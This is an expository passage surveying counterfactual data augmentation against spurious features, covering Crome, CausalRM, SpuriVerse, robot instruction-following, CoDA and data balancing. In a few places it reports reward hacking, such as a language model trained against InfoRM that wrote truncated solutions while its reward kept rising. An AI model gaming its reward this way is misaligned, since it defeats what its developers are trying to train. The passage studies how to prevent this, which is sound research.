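Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, apply label-changing edits to comparisons. As with the rewritten film reviews, nobody has to list the spurious features. Their method, Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling), has five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question and its two answers and names five attributes that should determine quality, such as accuracy. For each attribute, it lists five things that would raise or lower it.
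2. It rewrites the rejected answer to be better on one attribute at a time, and the chosen answer to be worse on one at a time. Each rewrite forms a new pair with its own original.
3. A language model checks that each rewrite changed the intended attribute and nothing else.
4. Crome attaches an unrelated question to pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, and labels these pairs as ties.
5. A reward model trained only on the original comparisons predicts the label of every new pair. Crome keeps the pairs for which the predicted probability is off by more than 0.2.

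The result is about 3.5 times as large as the original set of roughly 60,000 comparisons. The loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest when the two scores are equal. (The full objective in the paper has a minus sign in front of this term, which would push tied scores apart. It is probably a slip, since the text describes the opposite aim.)

As an invented example, suppose someone asks why ice floats. The chosen answer, A, is "Great question! Water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water." The rejected answer, B, is "Ice floats because it contains trapped air." Crome could add these pairs:

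| Kind of pair | Question | First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer made less accurate | Why does ice float? | A | "Great question! Water shrinks when it freezes, so ice is more dense than liquid water." | First is better |
| Rejected answer made more accurate | Why does ice float? | "Ice floats because water expands on freezing." | B | First is better |
| Unrelated question | How do I change a bicycle tyre? | A | B | Tie |

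In the original comparison, the better answer is also longer and opens with a compliment. Both answers have the compliment in the first row of the table, and neither does in the second. The lengths match in both rows, so only accuracy explains the labels. In the third row, A is still longer, more flattering and right about ice, but it doesn't help with changing a tyre. A reward model that gives a bonus for every compliment is penalized on that row.

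A reward model could, however, satisfy all the ties by giving the bonus only to answers that are on topic. Srivastava and colleagues write that the ties teach the model to reward bullet points "only if the content of the answer is relevant to the query". Nearly all the answers a language model writes during training are relevant, so this restriction leaves much of the problem in place.

The other new pairs do weaken spurious features in relevant answers by diluting the original comparisons. If the longer answer wins 70% of the original comparisons and half of the new ones, with a tie counting as half a win, its overall share falls to about 56%. The bonus that a model using only length gives the longer answer falls from 0.85 to 0.23. But Crome doesn't count pairs the way SPIRE counts photos, so the longer answer won't necessarily win half of the new pairs.

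### Crome's gains on benchmarks

RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers in ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome against training on the original data and against RRM, an earlier method that adds answers from other questions but does not edit particular attributes. They tested models that read both answers together and models that score each one separately.

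| Base model | How it reads the answers | Original data | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Together | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Separately | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Together | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Separately | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Together | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Separately | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

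Most of the improvement came from safety and reasoning. In the first row, Crome scored 87.1% on safety, compared with 74.7% for RRM. On the harder chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six comparisons.

reWordBench is a closer test of spurious features because it alters RewardBench's texts in ways that should not affect which answer is better, for example by paraphrasing them or adding quotation marks. With Gemma-2-9B reading both answers together, Crome scored 72.7%, RRM 64.7% and the model trained on the original data 60.0%. Crome already led RRM by 5.3 points on the unaltered texts, so only about 3 of the 8 points suggest greater resistance to the alterations. On held-out comparisons from the training source, Crome scored 74.0%, slightly below the 74.6% without augmentation. SPIRE had a similar small cost on COCO's own mix of photos.

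Every kind of tie that Srivastava and colleagues tried was better than none. Ties that used unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from keeping the original question and rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content but not its style. These ties penalise the reward model for scoring relevant answers higher because of their style, which may be why they helped on reWordBench. Their weakness is that any difference in quality left after the rewrite also gets the label "tie".

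Replacing Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, a weaker model, reduced Crome's lead over RRM from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues interpret the remaining lead as evidence that the method does more than pass on Gemini's knowledge. That seems right, but neither baseline trained on Gemini's rewrites, and the loss of half the lead suggests that passing on knowledge is a large part of what the method does.

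### Naming the right attribute and changing nothing else

Crome relies on a language model to name the qualities that make an answer good and then change only those. In one example from Srivastava and colleagues, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming, and Gemini lists the relevant qualities as accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Format is a fair choice, since the user asked for a table. Conciseness is harder to separate from length, which the paper gives as an example of a spurious feature.

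Some edits also changed more than the intended attribute. To make the chosen answer less clear, Gemini deleted the explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat, which also made the answer shorter and less complete. To make the rejected answer more accurate, Gemini added that explanation, which also made the answer longer and more complete. The automatic check passed nine of the ten rewrites, including these two, and failed only the attempt to make the rejected answer more concise.

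The labels are still right, because the clearer and the more accurate versions are better. But the longer answer is preferred in both pairs, which strengthens the correlation between length and preference that Crome is meant to weaken. The rewrite that made the chosen answer less concise has the opposite effect, because it made the worse answer longer by adding repetition. Whether these effects cancel over the whole dataset depends on which pairs pass the filter. A single example cannot show how common such edits are. If Gemini leaves out an attribute, the rewrites are incomplete edits of the kind that Joshi and He studied.

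In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that changing a core feature never changes a spurious one, so it does not cover edits that improve completeness, which usually add words. They acknowledge such side effects, which is why they also attach unrelated questions to the rewritten pairs. The abstract of the 2026 conference version also describes the attributes more cautiously, as ones that are causally relevant or that the language model "deems to be" so.

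Another option is to ask the people who make the comparisons to explain their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, 2026) trains reward models on preferences that come with a stated reason. It reports, at best, 1.5 times the baselines' reward accuracy when the data change, and twice their performance when the reward model guides behaviour in new tasks. However, collecting reasons takes more of people's time.

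### Rewrites as tests of a reward model

Rewrites can also show what an existing reward model relies on. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes two answers that a reward model has scored and has a language model propose behaviours that might explain the difference in score. It then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

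GPT-4o's explanations passed both checks only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. He and colleagues trained smaller language models on the results of such checks, which raised the rate to between 38% and 48%. Some explanations may have failed because the rewrite was poor. The results show that a plausible explanation needs testing, but they don't measure how well Gemini names attributes for Crome, because the tests concern what a reward model rewards rather than what it should reward.

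He and colleagues repair a reward model by picking out behaviours that seem unrelated to quality and adding them to rejected answers, leaving the chosen answers unchanged. These edits preserve the label, since a bad answer with bullet points is still bad. They report less reward hacking on benchmarks, with general accuracy largely intact. As in SPIRE, the number of edits matters. For example, if exactly one answer has bullet points in each of 100 comparisons, that answer might win 70 times. Adding bullet points to the rejected answer in 40 other comparisons, where neither answer had any, means that the answer with bullet points wins 70 times out of 140. Further edits would make bullet points evidence of a bad answer.

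*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses rewrites to weight each comparison, without adding them to the training data. Simple rules strip formatting, wordiness or stock phrases from the chosen answer. If this changes the margin between the two answers' scores a lot, or the rejected answer now scores higher, the original comparison gets less weight at that training step, down to a minimum of a tenth.

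On the hard part of RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% and Qwen3-8B's from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy on the easy part hardly changed. Guessing between two answers would score 50%, so the smaller model had been misled before and now did no better than chance. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%, because the model had not yet learned the patterns that the rewrites were meant to detect.

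### Splitting the representation instead of editing answers

CausalRM, developed by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, needs no rewrites. An ordinary reward model calculates the score from the network's whole internal list of numbers. CausalRM derives two shorter lists from it, a "causal" one with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" one with 512, and calculates the score from the causal list alone. Training adds three pressures:

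- Both lists pay a penalty for the amount of information they carry.
- The two lists together must allow the network to reconstruct the original one.
- A second predictor tries to guess people's preferences from the non-causal list, and the network learns to make it fail.

This objective does not distinguish length from accuracy. If longer answers win most of the training comparisons, length helps to predict preferences, so the second predictor will fail only if length is kept out of the non-causal list. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part can be recovered if the data come from several environments in which the spurious features vary and the causal list looks the same. But the training objective has no term for environments, so the case for CausalRM rests on its test results.

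For the length test, Yang and colleagues sorted correct solutions to maths problems into bins by length and compared the average score in each bin. The standard deviation across bins was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.14 for a version of CausalRM with a single list, and 0.09 and 0.12 for MMD and ODIN, two methods that were given length as the feature to ignore. But the solutions in different bins answer different questions. A reward model might score every answer to a hard problem lower, which would affect the bin averages but not the comparison between two answers to the same problem. Padding individual solutions and rescoring them would test the effect of length more directly.

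For the flattery test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of dialogues, then trained reward models on this data. In testing, they added it to 30% of each. The table shows each method's accuracy and its change, in percentage points, from the same method trained on unaltered data.

| Reward model | Test data from the training source | Other datasets |
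|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% (−11.4) | 53.9% (−5.8) |
| GoalRM | 62.2% (−8.9) | 56.9% (−3.8) |
| InfoRM | 66.8% (−4.0) | 57.3% (−2.5) |
| CausalRM | 70.6% (−1.7) | 61.2% (−1.1) |

GoalRM trains the network's representation to separate good answers from bad ones, and InfoRM compresses it into a single short list. When only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, that answer was the chosen one about 94% of the time. If the phrase was added to each test answer independently, 42% of test pairs would have it in only one answer, and in half of those pairs it would be in the wrong answer. A model that always followed the phrase in these pairs, and matched the standard model's clean-data accuracy on the rest, would score about 62%. The standard model scored 59.2%, so it behaved much as if it relied completely on the phrase.

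CausalRM relied far less on the phrase. However, the phrase neither praises the user nor agrees with them, so the experiment tests resistance to a stock opening rather than to real flattery, which varies in wording and depends on what the user believes.

### Better reward models and better language models

A reward model is useful only if training against it improves the answers. Srivastava and colleagues did not train a language model with Crome. Instead, they had Gemma-2-9B write up to 32 answers to each question, used Crome and RRM to each select the best one, and had GPT-4 compare the two selections. With 4 answers to choose from, Crome's selection won 28% of the time and lost 14%. With 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. Crome won about twice as often as it lost in both cases, and its share of wins rose because there were fewer ties.

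Choosing from more candidate answers by Crome's scores still made the selected answers less safe. With 2 candidates per harmful request, 32.2% of the selected answers were harmful, and with 32 candidates, 39.4% were. The increase for RRM was larger, from 32.5% to 41.7%.

Yang and colleagues trained language models with reinforcement learning. They also tested whether each reward model's score fell when they replaced the correct final answer in a maths solution with a wrong one, which changes the label. In the table, the accuracies of the reward models and the trained language models are averages over five maths datasets from outside the training source. The edit test covers these five datasets and two others.

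| Reward model | Picks the better answer | Score falls when the final answer becomes wrong | Accuracy of the trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 29.1% | 49.9% |
| Standard | 83.0% | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 70.1% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 86.1% | 89.6% |

The language model scored 80.0% before this training. CausalRM was best on every measure. Ordinary reward accuracy barely separates the other three reward models, which are within a point of one another, but the language models trained with them scored from 49.9% to 88.5%. The language model trained with InfoRM often wrote truncated solutions without the required final answer, while its reward kept rising.

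The edit test, by contrast, ranks the four reward models in the same order as the language models trained with them. Four models from one paper are too few to establish a rule, and the final answer to a maths problem is an unusually easy core feature to edit. Still, a reward model whose score rarely falls when the answer becomes wrong does little to train a language model to answer correctly.

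## Vision-language models, robot policies and structured data

Crome replaced the question in an input with an unrelated one and kept the answers. Vision-language models and robot policies also take inputs with several parts, so an edit can change a photo but not the question about it, or an instruction but not the scene. The new label is harder to get for a robot, because the correct output is a movement that someone has to demonstrate or calculate.

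### Misleading photos and their questions

Suppose a photo shows someone holding an umbrella in bright sunshine, and a vision-language model asked about the weather answers "rainy". Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 patterns of this kind into a benchmark called SpuriVerse. They built it in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks. It got 11,225 wrong.
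2. They had GPT-4o sort these errors, and it attributed 1,717 of them to a spurious feature. Human annotators accepted 194.
3. For each accepted error, GPT-4o described two new scenes with the same correct answer, one with the spurious feature and one without it.
4. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene, and people checked them.
5. Yang and colleagues kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the pictures with the feature.

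The new pictures preserve the label because the answer is set first and the generator has to fit the scene to it. But they are whole new images rather than edited copies, so the two sets can differ in more than the umbrella. The cut-off of 30 points is also a difference of only three pictures in ten. A model with an even chance of being right on every picture, with or without the feature, would show such a gap 13% of the time, and at least one of three such models would show it about a third of the time. Models rarely have chances that even, but a few of the 124 patterns may have passed by chance.

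SpuriVerse contains the 124 original photos and, for each photo, the ten generated pictures with the spurious feature. The best of 15 models scored 37.9% on the original photos in the preprint and 35.0% in the version that Yang and colleagues published later in 2025. Both scores are below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 68% and 85%.

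Scores below chance exaggerate the models' weakness, because SpuriVerse includes only photos that GPT-4o got wrong, and other models probably share many of its errors. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test. The best model on them was o4-mini, which scored 50.5%, compared with 83.7% on ordinary questions. A prompt that warned about spurious features raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original photos from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by only two points.

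### Learning to ignore patterns that were not in training

Yang and colleagues also tested whether training on some spurious patterns helps with others. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 80% of the patterns and tested them on the rest. The table shows their accuracy on the original photos for the unseen patterns and on ordinary questions.

| Training data | Unseen patterns, Llama | Unseen patterns, Qwen | Ordinary questions, Llama | Ordinary questions, Qwen |
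|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Original misleading photos | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Training on the generated pictures raised accuracy on unseen patterns by about 40 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned more generally to ignore dominant but unreliable cues and use the whole scene. If so, augmentation would not need a separate set of edits for every spurious feature.

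But the models may also have learned to reject the tempting answer. That answer is wrong in every generated training picture, so this data reverses the correlation instead of balancing it. If all the questions have either two or four options, the 40.7% accuracy from guessing implies that about 63% have two. A model that always rejected the tempting answer and guessed among the others would then score about 75%, close to what the fine-tuned models achieved. The fine-tuned models still answered most ordinary questions correctly, so they can't have followed this rule everywhere, but a weaker version of it would explain why they lost 14 to 17 points on those questions.

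A balanced training set, with umbrellas in the rain as well as in the sun, would help separate the two explanations. Adding ordinary questions, as in the last row of the table, makes the set more balanced. It recovers about half of the loss on ordinary questions but lowers the score on unseen patterns by 9 to 14 points.

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not show how current models would do on SpuriVerse. Newer results on other tests suggest that the problem persists. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its repair reduced errors caused by backgrounds in several models, including the recent Qwen3.5-9B. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 CLIP-style models. When only model size varied, larger models were on average 2.6% more accurate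 on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2% lower.

The spurious feature can also be a whole part of the input, such as the text of a question. The Decoder describes a study in which four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six visual benchmarks without seeing any images. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing on multiple-choice questions, and a model that can answer without an image may still use one when it is provided. Swapping in an image that changes the correct answer would better test whether the model uses it.

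### Robots that follow the scene and ignore the instruction

Robot policies tend to have the opposite problem, relying on the image and neglecting the text. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Its training data often contain many demonstrations of one task in each scene, so the scene alone predicts the correct movement almost perfectly. The policy can then do well in training without learning what the instruction means.

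Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested how much robot policies depend on instructions by deleting them. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, the policy π0.5 succeeded 96.9% of the time with instructions and 51.7% without them. Another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 97.1% to 69.1%. In one part of LIBERO, all the tasks share a scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. Both policies succeeded on that part about 98% of the time with instructions and 10% without. Policies can therefore learn to use language when the training data make it necessary.

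Fang and colleagues then kept LIBERO's scenes and wrote new instructions for them, such as picking up an object that had previously been part of the background. On these 50 tasks, π0.5 followed the new instruction 13.2% of the time and carried out the old task 60.9% of the time. Fang and colleagues also removed the old task's object from some scenes, much as SPIRE removes a person from a photo. This raised three policies' average success on the new instructions from 20% to 40%, so the old object had been causing failures on tasks the policies could otherwise do.

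Changing a robot's instruction is a label-changing edit, where the label is the correct actions. The new instruction is easy to write, but the new label is harder to obtain, because a recording of a robot picking up the middle cup does not show how to pick up the left one. Fang and colleagues had people demonstrate the new tasks on a real robot arm. They gave the π0.5 policy 20 demonstrations of each usual instruction and zero, one or two of each unusual one.

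They combined this with counterfactual action guidance (CAG), which changes how the policy acts after training. CAG calculates one movement from the image alone, a_v, and another from the image and the instruction, a_vl. The robot then makes the movement

a_v + ω(a_vl − a_v).

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary policy. A larger ω amplifies the instruction's effect. For example, suppose the usual cup is on the right and the instruction names the cup on the left. Given only the image, the policy would move the gripper 4 cm to the right, and adding the instruction would reduce this to 1 cm. With ω = 1.5, the value Fang and colleagues used for π0.5, the movement is 4 + 1.5 × (1 − 4) = −0.5, or half a centimetre to the left.

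They ran ten trials of each of four unusual tasks: picking up the left or right cup instead of the middle one, and putting a cup on a plate or in a basket instead of stacking it. The table shows the number of successes.

| Demonstrations per unusual instruction | Left, without → with CAG | Right | Plate | Basket | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 8 |
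| 1 | 1 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 2 → 7 | 2 → 6 | 8 → 20 |
| 2 | 4 → 8 | 2 → 5 | 8 → 9 | 8 → 8 | 22 → 30 |

The two remedies complement each other. CAG increased the total at every level, and CAG with one demonstration did almost as well as two demonstrations without it. But CAG couldn't replace demonstrations, since three of the four tasks never succeeded without them. It can only amplify the policy's existing response to the instruction. With only ten trials, the results for individual tasks are noisy, so the totals are more reliable.

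Even in the last row, the usual tasks had ten times as many demonstrations as the unusual ones, so the data were still far from balanced. Two demonstrations raised the total from 3 to 22, probably because π0.5 had already learned to handle objects from earlier data and mainly needed to learn which object to choose. In simulation, where Fang and colleagues added no demonstrations, CAG raised π0.5's success on the unusual instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%. OpenVLA-OFT, which hardly responded to instructions, improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

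Counterfactual labels can make use of existing recordings. *CAST* (2025) compares a policy trained with such labels to an otherwise identical one trained only on descriptions of what the robot had done. The policy without counterfactual labels largely ignored language. It did well on instructions like moving between rows of chairs, which a robot can follow just by avoiding collisions. The policy with counterfactual labels succeeded twice as often at handling objects when distracting objects in the scene made several actions plausible.

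### Recombining recorded episodes

Sometimes the correct outcome of a counterfactual can be assembled from two recordings. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns which actions earn rewards, and it can learn from recorded *transitions*, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduced CoDA, which swaps a part between two transitions when, in both, that part and the rest of the transition do not influence each other.

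As an invented example, consider two pucks on a line, with positions in centimetres:

| | Puck A | Puck B |
|---|---|---|
| Recording 1 | slides from 10 to 12 | rests at 80 |
| Recording 2 | rests at 30 | slides from 60 to 55 |
| Recording 3 | rests at 40 | slides from 14 to 11 |
| A from recording 1, B from recording 2 | slides from 10 to 12 | slides from 60 to 55 |
| A from recording 1, B from recording 3 | slides from 10 to 12 | slides from 14 to 11 |

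The fourth row is a valid new transition. Each puck moves as it did in its own recording, so the next state needs no new measurement. The last row is impossible because the pucks would have to pass through each other. CoDA therefore checks for interactions in both sources and in the combination. In one experiment, Pitis and colleagues treated objects as independent if they were more than 10 cm apart. In others, a network learned to predict which objects influence each other.

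The reward may depend on both pucks, so CoDA must recalculate it with a known rule or a learned model. Swapping m independent parts among n transitions gives up to nᵐ combinations, so 1,000 transitions with two pucks give up to a million. Random swaps also weaken any correlation between the pucks' positions.

Pitis and colleagues measured how efficiently agents learned, not whether they stopped relying on a named spurious feature. On a version of Pong with 25,000 recorded transitions, adding an equal number of recombined transitions raised the mean success score from 13.2 to 43.8. With 50,000, the same step raised it from 22.8 to 66.6, slightly above the 63.0 that agents reached with 100,000 recorded transitions and no augmentation. Adding five recombined transitions per original usually did slightly worse than adding three, which Pitis and colleagues attribute to the shift in the data.

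Part of that shift arises because a swap is valid only when the objects do not interact. CoDA therefore recombines only those moments, and collisions become rarer in the augmented data. A valid swap also requires the same physics in both recordings. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one of them icy. Even if nothing touches the moving object in either room, a slide recorded on ice would be wrong on a dry floor.

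CoDA also fails when two parts share a cause. If a robot's hook is touching two boxes, the next position of each box depends on the hook, so CoDA can't simply replace either box with one from another recording. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) handles this case by predicting the outcome. It first generates new combinations of states and actions in which each set of interacting things, such as the hook and one box, looks as it did in the recordings. A learned model that accounts for which things influence which others then predicts the next state.

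In the test, every recording showed a robot sweeping only one of two boxes to the side of a tabletop and leaving the other in the centre. The new task was to sweep both boxes to the same side, which no recording showed. The table lists the success rates of two standard learning algorithms.

| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| MoCoDA | 20.7% | 38.7% |
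| MoCoDA, with box positions balanced | 64.7% | 84.0% |
| Balanced, but predicted by a model that ignores which things interact | 15.3% | 26.0% |

Balancing made a large difference. MoCoDA preserves how common each arrangement of the hook and one box was, so two arrangements that are each rare are very rare together. The method in the third row corrects this by making all combinations of box positions about equally common, which resembles SPIRE's balanced distribution. This method also uses knowledge of the task, since someone had to decide that the boxes' positions were what mattered.

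The last row shows how much the benefit depends on the new labels. Most of it disappeared when the labels came from a model that ignored the structure, because that model predicted the next state poorly in unfamiliar arrangements. Even a structured model is reliable only if the recordings cover each set of interacting things. If the boxes never touched in the recordings, the model cannot reliably predict what happens when they collide. Both methods also need a list of separate objects, which a camera image does not provide.

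### Edits that make a record impossible

For tables, graphs, audio and time series, we also have to ask which parts can change independently. Suppose a table lists a customer's savings, current account balance and total, and savings are a spurious feature for predicting whether the customer repays a loan. Changing only the savings would create an artifact, because the balances would no longer add up to the total. A model could also calculate the original savings by subtracting the current account balance from the total, so the edit would not remove the spurious feature.

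Updating the total as well fixes the arithmetic but may create another problem. If total wealth affects repayment, the edit has changed a core feature and the old label may be wrong. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, state the condition precisely. If f is the true effect of the inputs on the outcome, and g turns an input x into its edited version, a label-preserving edit must satisfy

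f(g(x)) = f(x).

Akbar and colleagues show that such an edit is equivalent to intervening on the process that produced the inputs. The edit can therefore reduce the bias from a hidden common cause if it changes the spurious features.

A small linear example shows by how much. Suppose that a hidden cause C affects both the outcome and a column x₂, which has no effect of its own:

outcome = x₁ + C and x₂ = C + noise,

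where x₁ is independent of the rest and both C and the noise have variance 1. Linear regression gives x₂ a weight of 1/2. Replacing each x₂ with a copy that has extra random noise of variance s lowers the weight to 1/(2 + s), which is 1/4 for s = 2 and 1/10 for s = 8. Only replacing the column with unrelated values brings it to zero. But if the table also has a column x₃ that always equals x₂ and stays unedited, the regression can use x₃ instead, and the edits achieve nothing.

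In a graph, the constraints come from the connections. Removing a bond from a molecule's graph can leave an atom with too few bonds, and repairing the molecule may change its chemical properties. Removing a friendship from a social network changes both people's number of friends and perhaps the shortest paths between many others. If a model also takes any of these quantities as separate inputs, they will contradict the edited graph unless they are recalculated.

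In audio, adding a sound is easier than removing one, because sounds add together. Mixing traffic noise into a recording of speech gives a realistic result and usually preserves the words, as long as the noise does not drown them out. In a time series, neighbouring values depend on each other, so raising a single temperature reading by 20° creates a jump that no weather would produce. Raising the whole series may change the season that the model is supposed to predict.

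Mohebbi and colleagues measured how their edits to tables affected overall error, but not whether they reduced reliance on a particular column. A direct test would choose a column, train with and without the edits, and compare accuracy on real records where that column's usual link with the label is absent. One could follow CoDA's approach and swap whole blocks of related columns, such as savings, current account and total, between real records. This keeps the arithmetic within each block intact. As with the pucks, someone would still have to check that the new combination is possible and that the block does not affect the label.

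## Why one strategy does not fit every problem

Most of the methods so far try to make the label independent of the spurious feature. This is enough for some tasks but not for others, even when the table of groups looks the same. Whether it is enough depends on how the data were generated, which a *causal diagram* can show with arrows from causes to the things they influence.

### The direction of one arrow

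In an *anti-causal task*, the label determines the core features. Someone decides to write a 7, and that decision determines the strokes on the page. In a *causal task*, the core features determine the label. The content of a product review, for example, influences whether readers rate it as helpful. In both kinds of task, a hidden common cause can link the label to a spurious feature:

- Anti-causal: core features ← label ← hidden cause → spurious feature
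- Causal: core features → label ← hidden cause → spurious feature

Only the first arrow differs, but it affects what happens when someone selects examples by label. Suppose the spurious feature of the digits is their colour. Red 7s and blue 7s have the same mix of strokes, so changing the number of each in the data does not affect the strokes. Among reviews with the same rating, however, content varies with the spurious feature. If readers found a vague review helpful, something other than its content probably worked in its favour. Vagueness among helpful reviews is therefore a sign of the hidden cause, and so of the spurious feature.

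### Four tests of balancing

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tested *joint balancing*, which makes the label Y and the spurious feature Z independent without editing any examples. If X is the input and P the training distribution, the balanced distribution is

Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z) × P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z).

The fraction is each example's weight. It is above 1 when the example's combination of label and feature is rarer than it would be if the two were independent, and below 1 when the combination is more common. Subsampling and reweighting both approximate Q.

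The tests covered four cases:

- **Simple anti-causal.** A network decides whether a handwritten digit is below or above 5. A strip of red or blue noise at the top of the image usually matches the label.
- **Causal.** A language model predicts from the text of an Amazon review whether readers found it helpful. Common words carry a meaningless ending, such as "thexxxx" or "theyyyy", that is correlated with the rating.
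- **Second hidden feature.** The digit images also have a green cross on the left or right, which is correlated with the label too. Balancing covers only the noise.
- **Entangled features.** The noise is blue if either Y or Z is 1, and red otherwise, so its colour depends on the digit as well as on Z.

| Case and training data | Accuracy on the model's own training distribution | Accuracy without the correlation | Worst-group accuracy |
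|---|---|---|---|
| Simple anti-causal, correlated | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Simple anti-causal, balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Causal, only the classes balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Causal, jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Second hidden feature, jointly balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Entangled features, jointly balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well in the simple anti-causal case. A second classifier could recover the colour of the noise from the first network's internal features 99.6% of the time before balancing and 48.6% afterwards, which is about the same as guessing.

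In the causal case, worst-group accuracy rose but stayed below the 50% expected from guessing. Schrouff and colleagues also describe the fall in accuracy from 65.8% to 57.4% as a major drawback. But the two figures come from different distributions, and the 65.8% was helped by the correlation. On the same uncorrelated data, balancing raised accuracy by 2.5 points. Their comparison of balancing with penalties, described below, is better evidence that balancing wastes information in this task.

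With the second hidden feature, the green cross still predicted the label after balancing. The table doesn't include an unbalanced model for this case or the entangled one, so it shows that a problem remained after balancing, but not whether balancing helped.

The score of 0.0% in the entangled case comes from test images that have red noise and a label of 1, all of which the model gets wrong. In training, red noise appears only when Y and Z are both 0, so a model can answer 0 whenever it sees red and never be wrong. If the model were right on every red test image with a label of 0 and on 84% of the blue ones, its accuracy over four equal groups would be 67%, which matches the table.

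### Why balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow

Schrouff and colleagues show that balancing amounts to deleting the arrow from the hidden cause to the spurious feature in the simple anti-causal diagram, but not necessarily in other diagrams.

An invented example shows what goes wrong in a causal task. Suppose readers are more generous to reviews of popular products, and buyers of those products always use a certain stock phrase. There are 400 reviews, each either detailed or vague and either with or without the phrase, with 100 in each combination. Among the detailed reviews, readers found 90 of those with the phrase helpful and 60 of those without it. Among the vague reviews, they found 40 with the phrase helpful and 10 without it.

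Overall, 65% of the reviews with the phrase are helpful, compared with 35% of the others. Joint balancing weights the two common combinations of phrase and rating by 0.77 and the two rare ones by 1.43, which brings both shares to 50%. The table compares this with adding a copy of every review that switches the phrase but keeps the rating.

| | Original data | After reweighting | After editing every review |
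|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, detailed reviews: with phrase / without | 90% / 60% | 83% / 74% | 75% / 75% |
| Helpful, vague reviews: with phrase / without | 40% / 10% | 26% / 17% | 25% / 25% |
| Share of detailed reviews: with phrase / without | 50% / 50% | 42% / 58% | 50% / 50% |

After reweighting, the phrase is useless on its own but still helps a model that also uses the content. Reweighting also creates a new link between the phrase and the content. Deleting the arrow would have produced the last column instead.

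Schrouff and colleagues give two conditions under which the best model for the balanced data uses only the core features and has the same error however the spurious correlation changes:

1. Among examples with the same label, the core features are unrelated to the spurious feature.
2. In the balanced data, the rest of the input adds nothing to what the core features reveal about the label.

The simple anti-causal case meets both conditions. The reviews fail both, and the cross and the entangled noise fail the second. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may still help when a task fails them. The trained network also has to come close to the best model. This requires internal features that separate the digit from the noise, which balancing cannot guarantee.

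### What changes when the examples are edited

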